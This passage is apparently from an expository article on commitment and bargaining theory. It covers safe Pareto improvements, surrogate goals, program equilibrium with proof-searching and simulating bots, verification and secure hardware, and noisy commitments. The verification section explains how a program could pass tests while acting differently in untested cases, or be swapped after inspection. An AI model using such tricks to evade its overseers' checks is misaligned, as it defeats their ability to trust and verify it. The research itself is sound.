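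The players' fair sets are guaranteed to overlap if they meet three conditions. Whatever the others do, each player must have some response that it regards as fair to itself. Any mixture of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable, and the acceptable responses must vary continuously, in a technical sense, as the others change their behaviour. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to prove that equilibria exist, then shows that some outcome lies in every player's fair set. Choosing the outcome in this overlap that is best for one player, and breaking ties in favour of the next, gives an efficient choice from the overlap.

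One of Garrabrant's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. Each player chooses a probability of cooperating, and both get 1 if they always cooperate. But each thinks it should have to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always does, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it also insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome if

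u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u₁)

and player 2 applies the same rule in reverse. In the best outcome that both accept, they cooperate about 77% of the time and get about 0.77 each. Armstrong's proposal would give them 0.8 each, so the added penalty costs each player about 0.03.

In another example, one player considers any outcome fair if that player cooperates with certainty, whatever the other does. The other player objects only to getting less than its opponent. Both then accept everything from full mutual cooperation to complete exploitation of the first player. All these outcomes are efficient, and the procedure chooses among them arbitrarily. The theorem guarantees that a mutually acceptable outcome exists, but it takes the fair sets as given and does not show that players would reveal them honestly.

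### Giving in to threats some of the time

The same calculation works for threats. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −100 in a crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be fair, and it gives each driver 2 on average. Suppose the other driver commits to going straight instead. If you swerve with probability p, they expect 5p − 100(1 − p), which is less than the 2 they would get from the coin toss if p is below 102/105, or about 97%.

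If the other driver has already thrown out the steering wheel and you swerve 97% of the time, you expect about −4. This is worse than the −1 you would get by always swerving, but far better than the −100 you would get by never swerving. The other driver would still have done better to agree to the coin toss. A crash is so bad for them that a small chance of one is enough to deter them. Even if they think there is only a one in ten chance that you follow this kind of policy, you can swerve up to 71% of the time and still make their commitment unprofitable.

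Ben's threat to destroy the harvest is harder to handle because carrying it out doesn't reduce his own payoff. Suppose Ann now thinks he should get 60, and he threatens to destroy 50 of her payoff unless she pays him enough to bring his total to 85. He gets 40 if she refuses, so to keep his expected payoff from exceeding 60, she can give in with a probability of at most 20/45, or about 44%. If she uses the ROSE value as her standard, his fair share is 40, the same as he gets when she refuses, so she should never give in.

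Graded refusal partly avoids the problem of deciding what counts as a threat. If a rock offers you $1 out of $10, you can treat it like a person making the same demand and accept with a probability just under 5/9. You then often get the dollar, and nobody gains by sending a rock instead of offering an even split. But you should always swerve for a boulder that nobody pushed, so you still have to judge whether someone pushed it.

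You also need to know what the other side stands to gain. If you have no idea, you cannot calculate a safe probability of giving in, so the only way to be sure you don't reward the threat is to refuse it every time.

### Making disagreement less harmful

The parties could make their refusals less destructive instead of refusing less often. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they play a game that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have played it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can send an army to demand it, or give it up and use the army only to defend its existing territory.

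| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland gives it up** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, who may still fail to avoid a war. The countries could also do without armies and send only their leaders to claim the desert. If both leaders claim it, there is no war and each country gets 1. Normally neither country would go without an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one.

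The parliaments can therefore give their commissions two new instructions, each valid only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions must not raise an army, and they must treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same values as before, so they should make the same demands. But where those demands would have led to war, they now lead to a harmless dispute that is actually worth 1 to each country.

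To define this precisely, let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play game G, and let u measure the payoffs of the original players. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every player with certainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives. Removing an action that is always worse than another does not change how they play, and they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scales of the payoffs.

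Nobody has to estimate how likely a war is. If the commissions happened to play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and they would fight one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

A safe Pareto improvement does not settle what is fair, and it cannot improve on an outcome that is already efficient. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the representatives might end up at (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. Both players would do better on average if they always got (3, 3), but this would not be a safe improvement, because the player who would have received 4 would get only 3.

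There can also be several safe improvements. If the countries could agree that Aliceland gets the desert whenever both leaders claim it, Aliceland would prefer that version and Bobbesia would prefer the original. They would then have to bargain over which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a player can avoid this bargaining by accepting whatever improvement the other proposes, and will often still gain.

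The idea grew out of "surrogate goals", which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. A party with a surrogate goal deliberately comes to care about something harmless, so that others threaten that instead. Suppose Ann becomes just as willing to pay to save a worthless scarecrow as to save her harvest. If burning the scarecrow is slightly easier for Ben, he will threaten the scarecrow. Ann pays as often as before, but if she refuses, she loses the scarecrow instead of her harvest.

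Later work gives the parties more ways to make such changes. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) has them play a "token game", whose moves matter only because the players have committed to real actions that depend on its result. The players can also commit to destroying some of their own utility, paying each other, or exchanging payments with an outsider, as in an insurance contract. In experiments, these methods did substantially better than earlier ones. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to a third party, such as a friend, who must choose which game two other people will play without knowing how they will play it.

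### A guarantee for incompatible demands

Parties might all be unwilling to adopt a change in advance even if it would leave every one of them better off. For example, a party might worry that agreeing to soften the consequences of failing to agree on a split would weaken its bargaining position. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for conditions under which each party would choose such a change for itself.

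In one example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. The payoffs are (3, 1) if they meet in the first slot, (1, 3) in the second, (1, 1) in the third, and (0, 0) if they do not meet. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. Each person thinks the other's program will probably demand its owner's favourite slot but yield to a program that never yields. Both therefore submit programs that never yield, and they do not meet.

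DiGiovanni and colleagues let programs renegotiate the outcome of their default policies. If both programs can renegotiate, they first work out what that outcome would be. If it is inefficient, each program names a set of better outcomes that it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs use a fixed rule to choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they carry out their default policies.

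The main theorem gives conditions under which players are willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. This payoff is 1 in the scheduling game and −1 in Chicken, where the worst efficient outcome for a driver is to swerve while the other goes straight. Two drivers who would otherwise have crashed therefore each do at least as well as if they alone had swerved. But the guarantee doesn't help two people who are dividing 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree, because the lowest efficient payoff is already 0.

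To see why players would accept this minimum, suppose the defaults would leave both people without a meeting. The first person adds to their set all outcomes that give the second person exactly 1, the minimum, and themselves at least 1. Both people prefer these outcomes to no meeting. If the second person makes the same kind of concession, the sets overlap at (1, 1). If the second person will accept (3, 1), the first person can still get it. But if the first person also offered outcomes worth 2 to the second, the second would have a reason to reject (3, 1) and hold out for one of those.

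The guarantee cannot be higher without stronger assumptions, because players with certain beliefs would be unwilling to concede more. As Macé notes, Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure also secures the minimum if everyone uses it, but Yudkowsky did not prove that each player would choose to use it.

The theorem requires players to commit independently, know all the payoffs, and be able to verify each other's programs. Players who are indifferent must also prefer to accept more outcomes. Each player must also be certain that the other will not punish it for adding these concessions, which is a more doubtful condition. DiGiovanni and colleagues argued that nobody would have a reason to punish them. In a later *Update for readers* on Macé's summary, one of the team called this argument "pretty questionable", crediting the objection to Lukas Finnveden. If the first player always offers the minimum, the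 second might respond by narrowing the set of outcomes it will accept from the first. One possible fix is to offer the concession only to programs that do not punish it, but the same researcher expressed little confidence that this works. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but there is less reason to expect real players to satisfy them.

### Cushioned conflict and higher demands

Making conflict less harmful can also make people more willing to risk it. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take greater risks. If Ben knows that a failed negotiation will end in a harmless dispute, he might demand 80 instead of 60. Ann can predict this, so she might refuse to make failure less harmful.

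The organisation's 2026 research agenda discusses two conditions that might reassure her. Under "participation independence", Ben makes the same demand whether or not Ann takes part in the safe Pareto improvement. Under "foreknowledge independence", his demand also does not depend on whether he expected her to take part. Which condition she should insist on is still an open question.

The answer affects when a party should adopt a surrogate goal. If Ann adopts hers before deciding what to demand, she already cares about the scarecrow and has no reason to make riskier demands than she would with her harvest at stake. If she first decides what to demand, knowing she will adopt the goal later, she can ask for more without worrying about a fire.

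One part of the agenda would test whether current AI models endorse commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and another would study which early decisions by developers could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This precaution is sensible in most situations, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if it could not reach anyone for approval. The Center also plans to use AI assistants for some of this research, although it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

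## When one party can verify the other's commitment to a split

Graded refusal wastes least when the other side is certain that the refuser will follow the policy. The simplest way to study this certainty is to suppose that each party leaves its decision to a computer program that can read the other program's code before acting. Neither party then has to rely on what the other says about its policy.

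Suppose Ann and Ben each have a pump on a shared well that holds 100 units of water. Each can share, by slowly drawing 50 units, or grab, by running the pump at full speed and spoiling some of the water. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben shares | Ben grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann shares** | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| **Ann grabs** | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so if they cannot check on each other, they both grab and waste 40. Each would prefer a policy of "take 50 if I can verify that you take at most 50, and otherwise grab". But it isn't obvious how a program could run this check when the other program is waiting for the result of the same check.

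### Comparing the code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoids the problem by having the programs compare their text. He builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither party could do better by submitting a different one. At the well, both parties could submit this program:

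*If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, grab.*

Later writers call this program CliqueBot. If Ann and Ben both submit it, the files match and each gets 50. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program grabs, and she can get at most 30. So neither has a reason to change programs, even though they play only once.

CliqueBot grabs even when the other program differs from it only in harmless details of wording. Oesterheld points out in *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that one extra space is enough. Writing "if the programs differ, grab; otherwise share" is also enough, although it expresses the same rule in a different order. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) notes that Howard and McAfee each proposed CliqueBot in the 1980s. Howard wrote his in the programming language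 BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula in mathematical logic, so the two versions would have defected against each other.

A program could include a list of other programs to share with, but someone would have to think of each one in advance. Ann and Ben could also agree on the exact text before submitting it. But the text specifies who takes how much, so they would have to settle the split first.

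### Searching for a proof

A more flexible program tries to prove what the other will do, however its author wrote it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, which later work calls DupocBot. The version for the well is:

*Search every possible proof of up to k characters. If one proves that the other program shares when it faces this one, share. Otherwise, grab.*

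The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs written in any language. The system must be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If Ben's DupocBot shares, it has found a proof that Ann's program shares, and soundness guarantees that Ann's program does. Ben can therefore never get 10 while Ann takes 80.

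Two DupocBots share with each other as long as k is large enough. This is hard to foresee because Ann's program shares only if it finds a proof that Ben's shares, and Ben's shares only if it finds a proof that Ann's does. Any such proof seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, without end, in which case both searches would fail and both programs would grab. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% guessed that the programs would grab.

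This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It applies to any statement S for which a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". The theorem guarantees that the system can then prove S itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, apply it to two programs that need not have the same text. Let A be the statement "Ann's program shares with Ben's" and B the statement "Ben's program shares with Ann's". The code of the two programs shows that:

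- If A has a proof, B is true, because Ben's program will find the proof and share.
- If B has a proof, A is true, for the same reason.

A proof of "A and B" would provide a proof of each, so if "A and B" has a proof, it is true. The system can prove this implication from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B". Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs share.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. In this case the sentence, L, is "if L has a proof, then both programs share". The argument has four steps:

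1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof that both programs share.
2. A proof that both programs share causes them both to share. So if L has a proof, both programs share.
3. This is exactly what L states, so the first two steps amount to a proof of L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and both programs share.

The argument doesn't require anyone to trace one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the necessary proofs fit within k characters if k is large enough.

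The theorem can lead to defection as well as sharing. Critch and colleagues also consider CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. The same argument shows that two CupodBots find a proof that they will both defect, and therefore do, even though CupodBot seems the friendlier program because it cooperates by default.

CupodBot does even worse against DupocBot, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). In the proof system used there, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. At the well, DupocBot would take 80 and leave CupodBot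 10. Critch and colleagues had suspected this outcome but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it and had a computer check the proof.

A party that shares unconditionally is also at risk. DupocBot shares with such a party, but Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with copies of itself and with programs like DupocBot, and it takes advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. So even a party that does not want to take more than its share has a reason to make its sharing conditional.

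Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the same reasoning. Two organisations would inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, the prediction is self-fulfilling. The suggestion rests partly on a conjecture that Löb's theorem has a simpler proof, closer to how people would reason about such a document.

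### Running the other program

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but it is often easy to run one and see what it does. Ann's program could run Ben's and copy the result. But if Ben's program does the same, it runs Ann's, which runs Ben's again, and neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop by adding an element of chance:

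*With a small probability ε, share. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do the same as it does.*

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations has a probability ε of ending at each step. If ε is 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program shares without running a simulation, the one before it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both parties always share. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

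If Ben's program always grabs, Ann's still shares with it 5% of the time. Ben gets 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 30 = 32.5 on average, which is less than the 50 he would get by sharing. Ann gets 29 on average, slightly less than the 30 she would get by always grabbing. Unlike DupocBot, her program does not fully protect her from exploitation, but the loss is small if ε is small.

With three parties, the simulations may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that each program would have to simulate two others, so each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. With ε at 0.05, that is 1.9 new runs, or more than 600 in the tenth layer of simulations. The runs are certain to end only if ε is at least one half. But at the two-party well, someone who always grabbed would get 55 on average against a program that shares half the time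 regardless, which is more than they would get by sharing.

A program could instead pick one of the others at random and simulate only that one. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Everyone gets 6 if all three players cooperate, but player 2 can get 11 by defecting. If player 1 alone punishes player 2, player 2 still gets 8. The punishment works only if player 3 also defects, which reduces player 2's payoff to 5. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees it defect, it can't tell whether player 3 defected for its own gain or to punish player 2, and therefore which of them to punish.

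Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines the number of layers of simulation. Each program can simulate all the others, but it gives them a shortened sequence, so every branch ends after that number of layers. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation. With this shared randomness, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its guaranteed minimum. If each program has only its own random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot sustain some of these payoffs, though the three-player example still has a solution.

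Programs that use proofs or simulations are less fragile than CliqueBot, but "robust" has no agreed definition for them. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who attended a conference presentation of the 2024 paper found this strange. Nobody has established how tolerant a program should be, either. If Ann's program shares only 95% of the time, Ben's should perhaps respond a little less generously, but it is unclear how much less.

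### What Ben has to verify

Ben's policy is to take 50 if he can verify that Ann takes at most 50. He has a piece of code, and to infer from it how much water Ann will end up with, he has to rely on four conditions.

The code Ben inspects must determine what Ann does. If she can switch the pump to manual, a proof about her program doesn't establish what the pump will do. In Tennenholtz's model, too, the computer works out which action each program selects but can't necessarily carry it out. Ann may also be able to undermine a program that makes random choices. Suppose her program refuses an unfair offer one time in five, which is enough to deter Ben from making it. If she can secretly rerun the program whenever it refuses, she will always end up accepting, so Ben will gain from making the offer.

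Sometimes a pair of policies does not determine any action. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Their solution is to make each policy respond to the text of the other policy instead of the resulting action. If each shop promised to charge $50 less than the price printed in the other's advertisement, both would charge $450.

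Ann must also be unable to replace the program after Ben has inspected it. Otherwise she could show him a DupocBot, wait until his program has committed to sharing, and then substitute a program that grabs. She would get 80 and he would get 10, even though his proof about the original program was correct.

Ben has to finish the check before he runs out of time or computing power. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CupodBot that can search only proofs of up to 10 characters, facing a program that always defects. The program will obviously defect, but proving this takes more than 10 characters, so CupodBot misses the proof and cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. DupocBot makes the safer mistake because it grabs when its search fails, but two DupocBots with too small a limit will waste 40 units of water even though both parties wanted to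 share.

A large limit does not help if the search takes too long, and the time needed to check every possible string in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search does not matter to their theorem, so a program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots could run on an ordinary computer, but leave building them as an open problem. The more the two programs differ, the harder it is to guess which proof to try. Ann therefore has a reason to write simple code, because Ben's program will reward her for sharing only if it can prove that she will share.

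Finally, the check must cover every resource and every situation that matters to Ben. He might prove that Ann's pump will never draw more than 50 units when she has a second pump, or when the limit applies only until the end of the month. Tests are especially likely to leave gaps. Duclaux and colleagues observe that if Ben only tries out Ann's program on a set of test cases, she can change what it does in every other case without his noticing. Testing then protects him only if the program cannot distinguish the real situation from a test. A proof can cover all situations, but only for the claim that Ben thought to prove.

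### Why verification does not choose the split

When all these conditions hold, many splits become stable. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any two-party game in which each party has a finite number of options. They construct a single set of commitment devices, which are rules for responding to the other party's device. In the resulting game, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each party at least its maximin value is the outcome of some equilibrium. The commitments are voluntary, since either party can decline to use a device and play the original game. Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games.

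The basic idea resembles CliqueBot. Each device plays its part in the agreed outcome if the other party has chosen a matching device. Otherwise, it holds the other party down to its maximin value. Nobody can gain by choosing a different device as long as the agreed outcome is worth at least that much to them. Tennenholtz had already proved a version of this, but his programs make their random choices independently, and this can be wasteful. Kalai and colleagues give the following example:

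| | Ben fights | Ben gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Ann gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The fair and efficient plan is to toss a coin to decide who gives way, which gives each party 5 on average. If they randomise separately, they will sometimes both fight or both give way, and the most each can average when both fight with the same probability is 3.125. Kalai and colleagues therefore build a joint lottery into the devices. In a simple version, each party secretly picks 0 or 1, and Ann wins if the numbers match. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot change the odds. A larger range of numbers allows other odds, so an average payoff of 8 for Ann and 2 for Ben, or the reverse, can be just as stable as 5 each.

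The same is true at the well, where each party can guarantee itself 30 by grabbing. If they can agree on limits other than 50, any division that gives both of them at least 30 can be stable. Ann could submit a program that takes 65 if it can verify that Ben takes at most 35, and otherwise grabs. If Ben reads this before choosing his own program, he does better to accept 35 than to end up with 30. But he could submit the same program with the roles reversed, and then both would grab even though each can read the other's demand. Safe Pareto improvements might make the clash less harmful, but Ann and Ben would still need some other way to decide who gets how much.

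Verification can support threats just as well as fair agreements. In the reservoir example, Ann can guarantee herself 10 if Ben has no means of destruction, and Ben can guarantee himself 40. The total is 90, so a stable efficient split can give Ann anything from 10 to 50. If Ben can destroy 50 of her payoff, her guaranteed minimum drops to −40, and the range widens to between −40 and 50. Suppose Ben's program releases the water only if Ann's program pays him 90, and otherwise keeps the water and ruins her harvest. Paying leaves her with −30, which is better than −40, so her best response is to pay. Schelling's threatener had to find a way to convince the victim that he could not back out, whereas Ben only has to show Ann his code.

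But Ann could equally well submit a program that pays 10.01 for the water and never pays more, whatever Ben's program threatens to do. Ben's best response is then to release the water, since he gets 40.01 by selling it and only 40 by carrying out his threat. Both outcomes are program equilibria. The ROSE and CoCo values are also within the range, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

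Being able to run someone's program in advance can also make threatening them worthwhile when it would otherwise be too risky. In the earlier game of Chicken, suppose 90% of drivers use programs that swerve when they face a program that always goes straight, and the rest never swerve. If Ben doesn't know which kind Ann has, always going straight would get him −5.5 on average, so he won't try it. If he can run her program first and sees that it swerves, he can submit a program that always goes straight and be sure of getting 5. Ann then gets −1, and would have been better off if Ben couldn't run her program. A program that followed graded refusal, swerving slightly less than 97% of the time against one that always goes straight, would not have this weakness.

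### Private information

Ben can read Ann's program and still not know how much she values the water. If only she knows, a policy that depends on her valuation gives her a reason to misstate it. Françoise Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) identifies the payoffs that conditional commitments can achieve in this case. As before, the payoffs must be feasible. Each party, knowing only its own information, must also expect at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Finally, no party can be able to gain by acting as if its private information were different. This last requirement can rule out efficient agreements that would have been stable if everyone had known everything.

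The parties may do better if they can prove what they know and attach conditions to revealing it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2023), lets each party's commitment determine both how that party acts and when it reveals its private information. The paper gives examples in which conditional revelation makes fully efficient outcomes possible but unconditional revelation does not.

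To see why Ann might want to attach a condition, suppose the water is equally likely to be worth 50 or 20 to her, and releasing it costs Ben 10. If Ben must name a price without knowing which, he does best to ask for 50. He then sells the water half the time and gains 20 on average, whereas a price of 20 would always gain him 10. But when the water is worth only 20 to Ann, she doesn't buy it, and they miss out on a joint gain of 10.

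Now suppose Ann can prove her valuation, for example by showing her contracts with her crop buyers. If she reveals it without conditions, Ben can charge her the full amount, so she gains nothing. Her program can instead reveal the figure only if Ben's program is bound to leave her a tenth of the gain. Ben then charges 46 or 19 and gains 22.5 on average, up from 20. Ann gains 4 or 1 instead of nothing, and Ben always releases the water.

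This works only if Ann can verify what Ben's program will do with the information. The program might keep a copy of her valuation and use it against her in the next negotiation, or sell it to her other suppliers. It is harder to verify that the program will not store or pass on her valuation than that it will not charge more than 46, because the first check must cover everything the program might do afterwards.

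### Secure hardware

Special computer chips could help with some of these problems. They have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or change it. The chip can also produce a cryptographic statement, called a remote attestation, that identifies the program it is running. Ben could read Ann's code, calculate its digital fingerprint, and check that it matches the one in the attestation, which would prevent Ann from showing him one program and running another.

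*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies how such chips might let parties commit to forgetting what they have learned. Buyers of information usually want to examine it before they pay, but have no reason to pay once they have seen it. If the buyer's program runs in a protected environment that deletes the information whenever there is no sale, the seller can safely let the program examine it. Ann could protect her valuation in the same way. The paper's results are theoretical, but the hardware already exists. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements showing that running AI models in a protected environment on one line of Nvidia chips reduced performance by no more than 7%.

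Researchers have still extracted secrets from these environments by measuring how long operations take, observing which parts of memory a program uses, and exploiting the way processors start work on instructions that may turn out not to be needed. Programmers can guard against some of these attacks. Ann and Ben would also have to trust the manufacturer, since false reports from the chip would make the verification worthless.

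Even a flawless chip would confirm only which program is running. Ben would still have to work out what the program does, which could take more time than he has if the code is complicated. The chip also covers only what happens inside it, so he would have to walk over to Ann's side of the well to find out whether she has a second pump.

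## What happens when each party models the other imperfectly

Ben will seldom be able to inspect Ann's code, her chip and her side of the well thoroughly enough to remove all doubt about her policy. More often he will have a signal about it that is right most of the time. A well-known result in economics suggests that a commitment might not work at all if he can't observe it perfectly, even if his signal is 99% accurate.

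### A commitment seen through noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, noticed that models of commitment usually assume that one party moves first and that the other sees this move perfectly. He kept the order of moves but let the second party occasionally misread the first party's move.

His example resembles a market with two firms. The leader can expand or not, and the follower can then give way or compete. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, lists the payoffs, with the leader's first:

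| | Follower gives way | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader does not expand** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better by not expanding, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore competes, and both get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader expands. The follower then gives way, because it gets 2 by giving way and only 1 by competing, and the leader gets 5.

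Suppose the follower sees a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. If the leader is certain to expand, the follower knows this, so it treats a signal of "did not expand" as an error and gives way anyway. The leader can then get 6 by not expanding, so it has a reason to change its strategy. If the leader is certain not to expand, the follower competes whatever the signal shows, and the leader has no reason to change. This second case is the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises, and it gives the leader 4, as if the follower had seen nothing. The same is true if the signal is wrong one time in a million.

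Bagwell shows that if the follower always has a single best response, noise leaves exactly the same equilibria in which neither party randomises as when both parties move at the same time. So noise undermines only commitments that the leader would like to abandon once the follower has responded. In the earlier game of Chicken, Ann still prefers to go straight if Ben is going to swerve, so her commitment to go straight can survive any amount of noise. At the well, she would rather grab if Ben is going to share, so even slight noise undermines her commitment to share. In this respect, noise threatens commitments to restraint more than commitments to aggression. But noise also weakens Ann's position in Chicken. If Ben is certain that she will swerve, he goes straight whatever signal he receives, and she then has to swerve even though she moves first.

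### Equilibria in which the leader sometimes deviates

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the parties randomise. If the noise is small, his game always has such an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation.

Let ε be the probability that the signal is wrong. In this equilibrium, the leader expands with probability 1 − ε. The follower always gives way after the signal "expanded", and after the signal "did not expand" it gives way with probability

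(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε)

With an error rate of 1%, the leader does not expand 1% of the time. A "did not expand" signal is then equally likely to be right or wrong, which makes the follower indifferent between its two options. The follower competes about half the time, just often enough to make the leader indifferent too.

| Error rate | Leader expands | Follower gives way after "did not expand" | Leader's expected payoff |
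|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | (never receives this signal) | 5.00 |
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

So a little noise reduces the leader's payoff only slightly. But once the error rate passes 25%, this equilibrium disappears and the leader's payoff drops from 4.50 to 4. Turocy finds the same limit by computing every equilibrium at different levels of accuracy.

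When the error rate is below 25%, the game has Bagwell's equilibrium and another in which the leader expands with probability ε. Van Damme and Hurkens used a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria to argue for the one that favours the leader. Such theories are contestable, and neither firm has a positive reason to randomise in exactly the right proportions, so it helps to know how people play in practice.

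### An experiment with envelopes

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 120 economics students play a version of Bagwell's game for money and divided them into three groups with error rates of 0%, 1% and 10%. In the groups with errors, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, hid it in an envelope, and drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the message on the outside would be true. The follower responded to the message and then opened the envelope. Everyone knew the error rate, played five rounds, and never met the same opponent twice.

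| Leaders who expanded, out of 20 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% errors | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% errors | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Leaders in the lower two rows learned to expand, whereas they would have learned to stop if Bagwell's equilibrium described their behaviour. Huck and Müller then ran a ten-round session with 22 more students and 10% errors. Only 3 of the 11 leaders expanded in the first round, but 9 did in each of the last three.

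The explanation is that followers treated the message as if it were the move itself. Across the sessions with errors, they competed after only 16 of the 212 messages saying that the leader had expanded, and leaders learned that expanding was profitable. By the last round, the leaders' behaviour was statistically consistent with the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured. The evidence on followers is more limited, because few of them received the opposite message in the later rounds. The journal version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) covers four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

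Experience seems to matter a lot, though. With 10% errors, most leaders did not dare to expand in the first round. Ann and Ben may negotiate over their water only once, and nobody will tell them afterwards what the other really did.

### More parties and costly looks

Other results also suggest that commitment can survive noise under certain conditions. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied games with any number of leaders and followers. They found that small noise always preserves something close to at least one of the reasonable outcomes under perfect observation, unless the payoffs contain certain coincidences, such as ties. Ben's threat to destroy the harvest involves a tie, because he loses nothing by carrying it out, so this guarantee may not apply to it.

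The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small observation cost leads to the same payoffs as if the follower could not observe the leader. The reason is much the same as in Bagwell's example: a follower who is already sure of the leader's move will not pay to see it, and a leader who isn't observed has no reason to stick to that move. Commitment regains its value in models where people make occasional mistakes, because the follower can then learn something by observing. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests in which the second mover decides how precise a signal to buy. These contests have a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

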